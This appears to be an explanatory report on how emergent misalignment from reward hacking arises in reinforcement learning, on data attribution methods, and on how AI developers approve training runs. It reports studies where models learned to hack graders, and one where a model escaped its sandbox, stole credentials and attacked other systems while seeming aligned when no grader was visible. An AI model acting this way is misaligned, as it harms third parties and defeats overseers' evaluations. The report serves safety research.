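*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce the study. The researchers used open models and their own hackable programming tasks. The models learned about the available hacks either from a prompt that described them and told the model not to use them, or from earlier training on about 70,000 invented news articles, papers and blog posts that described them. The researchers then gave each model six tests of misalignment. The table shows some of the runs in which models learned to hack, with the average taken over all six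 tests. In the lower half, runs of the same model differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

| How the model learned about the hacks | Model | Average misalignment | Highest rate on one test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the prompt | Olmo, 7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 18% |
| From the prompt | Olmo, 32 billion | 6.4% | 27% |
| From the prompt | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 4.1% | 18% |
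| From documents | Olmo, 7 billion, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| From documents | Olmo, 7 billion, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| From documents | Olmo, 32 billion, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| From documents | Olmo, 32 billion, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

The models consistently learned to hack, but how misaligned they became varied, so knowing that a model learned to hack does little to predict its misalignment. Changing only the random seed moved the highest misalignment rate from 39% to 65%. Some of the misalignment may not come from hacking. The 7-billion Olmo drifted slightly towards misalignment even when trained with the hacks disabled, so its increase over that baseline is less clear than the larger Olmo's. Training on the documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. In further runs, which used both the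 documents and the prompt because of a settings error, misalignment rose significantly in three models and fell significantly in the fourth.

Whether tasks are hackable doesn't determine whether models learn to hack, either. In the document runs, neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning on hackable tasks with two Qwen 3 models, which learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The topic of the training documents is no better a predictor. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to hack can increase or decrease hacking.

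A larger experiment suggests that scale and the kind of test both matter. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in), stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. But when a test had no visible grader or no way to score highly by misbehaving, the model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no research sabotage. Both of Anthropic's experiments fit the description "reinforcement learning on hackable production environments", though they produced different kinds of misalignment.

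### Removing one example or many

Data attribution works at the level of individual training examples. It estimates how a model's output would change if someone removed an example or gave it more or less weight. The direct method is to retrain the model without the example and compare the outputs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that doing this for every example takes one training run per example.

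In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted influence functions, an older statistical tool, to avoid the retraining. If n is the number of examples, removing example z changes the trained weights by approximately

(1/n)·H⁻¹·∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on that example and H measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. For the simplest model, which learns one number, the average of its data, the formula is easy to check. Take 100 examples with an average of 5, of which 50 are 15 and 50 are −5. Removing one of the 15s lowers the average by 0.101, and the formula says 0.100. Removing all fifty lowers it by 10, from 5 to −5, but adding up fifty separate estimates gives only 5. The estimates are good for single examples and wrong by half for the group.

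Summing the effects of removing single documents can fail in a worse way. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, but if both are removed, the model never learns the fact. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) therefore scores a whole subset by how much more uncertain the model would be about a question if the subset were left out of training. For a single example, the score agrees with the classical influence score. For a set, it favours examples that differ from one another, since near-copies add little.

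Another approach uses datamodels, which are learned functions that predict the result of training from the choice of training data. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) defines a datamodel for an input x as a function that takes any subset of the training data and returns approximately what a model trained on that subset would output for x. In the simplest form, each example has a fixed weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the examples in the subset. A datamodel is in effect a high-level causal model of training, with the choice of data as its cause. Researchers evaluate it by the two-route test, comparing its predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets.

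The retrained models are a noisy standard because two runs on identical data give different models. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to carefully measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a small set of 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 more with one example missing from each. Models with the same seed also shared starting weights and data order, so the missing example was the only difference. Covering all 1,024 sequences this way would take 51,250 runs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that, because of this noise, agreement with retrained models doesn't guarantee that a method will find the documents that actually support an answer. Redundant documents and distractors both lower the method's accuracy.

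One way around the noise is to ask how a particular model would have turned out with different data, as *MAGIC* (2025) does, rather than what a fresh training run would produce. Its method traces the influence of the data through the original training run and almost perfectly predicts the effect of removing data. That is the right question for someone investigating why an existing model misbehaves. An approver deciding on a future run can't use the answer in the same way, because that run will have its own random choices, which mattered a great deal in the Olmo experiments.

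Attribution also predicts one output at a time. To learn whether a group of documents makes a model more deceptive, researchers must first write questions that would elicit deceptive answers. To estimate the effect of reframing the documents, they have to treat the change as removing one group and adding another, and account for the redundancy between the two.

### What an approver has to know

Suppose an AI agent proposes a recipe for the next training run that doubles the batch size and the learning rate, replaces some of the fine-tuning data with security exercises, and adds 40 programming environments. Each change needs a different amount of detail.

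| Part of the recipe | Too coarse to approve | Detail that changes the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run settings | "The noise is unchanged" | The two values, and whether the team has tested that range |
| Fine-tuning data | "5% security exercises" | What the user asks for, the system prompt, and what the current model already does under it |
| Environments | "40 new coding tasks" | How often the current model hacks them, and what the prompt says about hacking |
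| A group of documents | "Low influence, one by one" | The estimated effect of removing the whole group |
| The order of stages | "We also pretrain on news articles" | What the articles describe, and what the model does after that stage alone |

She rarely needs to go down to a single example. Working at that level takes a lot of resources, and no result above depended on one document. The finest level at which she can act is usually a group of examples that share a framing.

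She can still use the software procedure of asking for several versions that fit the same description, but she has to train a model on each. She should also use more than one seed per version, since the two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo gave such different results. Small models make this practical, though the Qwen and GPT-OSS results show that behaviour found in a different or larger model may not appear in a small run.

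Some effects of a training change may go undetected even after it is made. OpenAI accidentally gave some of its automated graders access to models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. This risks teaching models to write reasoning that pleases the grader. The company's evidence suggested little effect. *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same evidence is consistent with models having mentioned worrying goals 0.1% of the time and then learned to stop mentioning them. Someone would have to read about 3,000 transcripts to be 95% sure of seeing a behaviour that rare even once.

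### At what level developers assess changes

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for approving reinforcement learning runs on its most advanced models. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that something is safe enough. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that a team should submit one before each run and that several senior managers should each be able to veto it. So OpenAI assesses the run as a whole. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which leaves out fine-tuning of the kind that Betley and colleagues did.

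Within the run, the guidelines cover some of the finer levels in the table above. They call for automated and manual reviews of training data and for graders that penalize hacking. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, also lists analysis of earlier runs. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, a cause that a description of the new run alone would omit. None of the three accounts includes a rule for deciding which changes between one run and the next need a new safety case.

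Other documents describe checks on models or at stages of development and release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models that the company has deployed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers typically plan evaluations during training and before and after deployment. These checks examine the trained model, so they can catch an effect that nobody predicted if someone tests for it under the right conditions. For example, Qi and colleagues' model would have passed many tests that had no visible grader.

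OpenAI has also used single numbers to describe progress in training. According to a forum post on its early *OpenAI Preparedness framework*, the company planned to evaluate dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Rewriting the requests around some insecure code would barely change compute, so that rule would not prompt a new evaluation. In late 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ in what they can do, and the company suggests combining the measure with other evaluations.

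An outside assessment is the closest match to the evidence on framing and reward hacking. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organizations examine its models and safeguards from within. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will test. The first is that training did not incentivize subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. To test it, Apollo will get training data, intermediate versions of models and records of interventions in training. Apollo will thus examine what the training rewarded, a level finer than the training run and coarser than the individual example.
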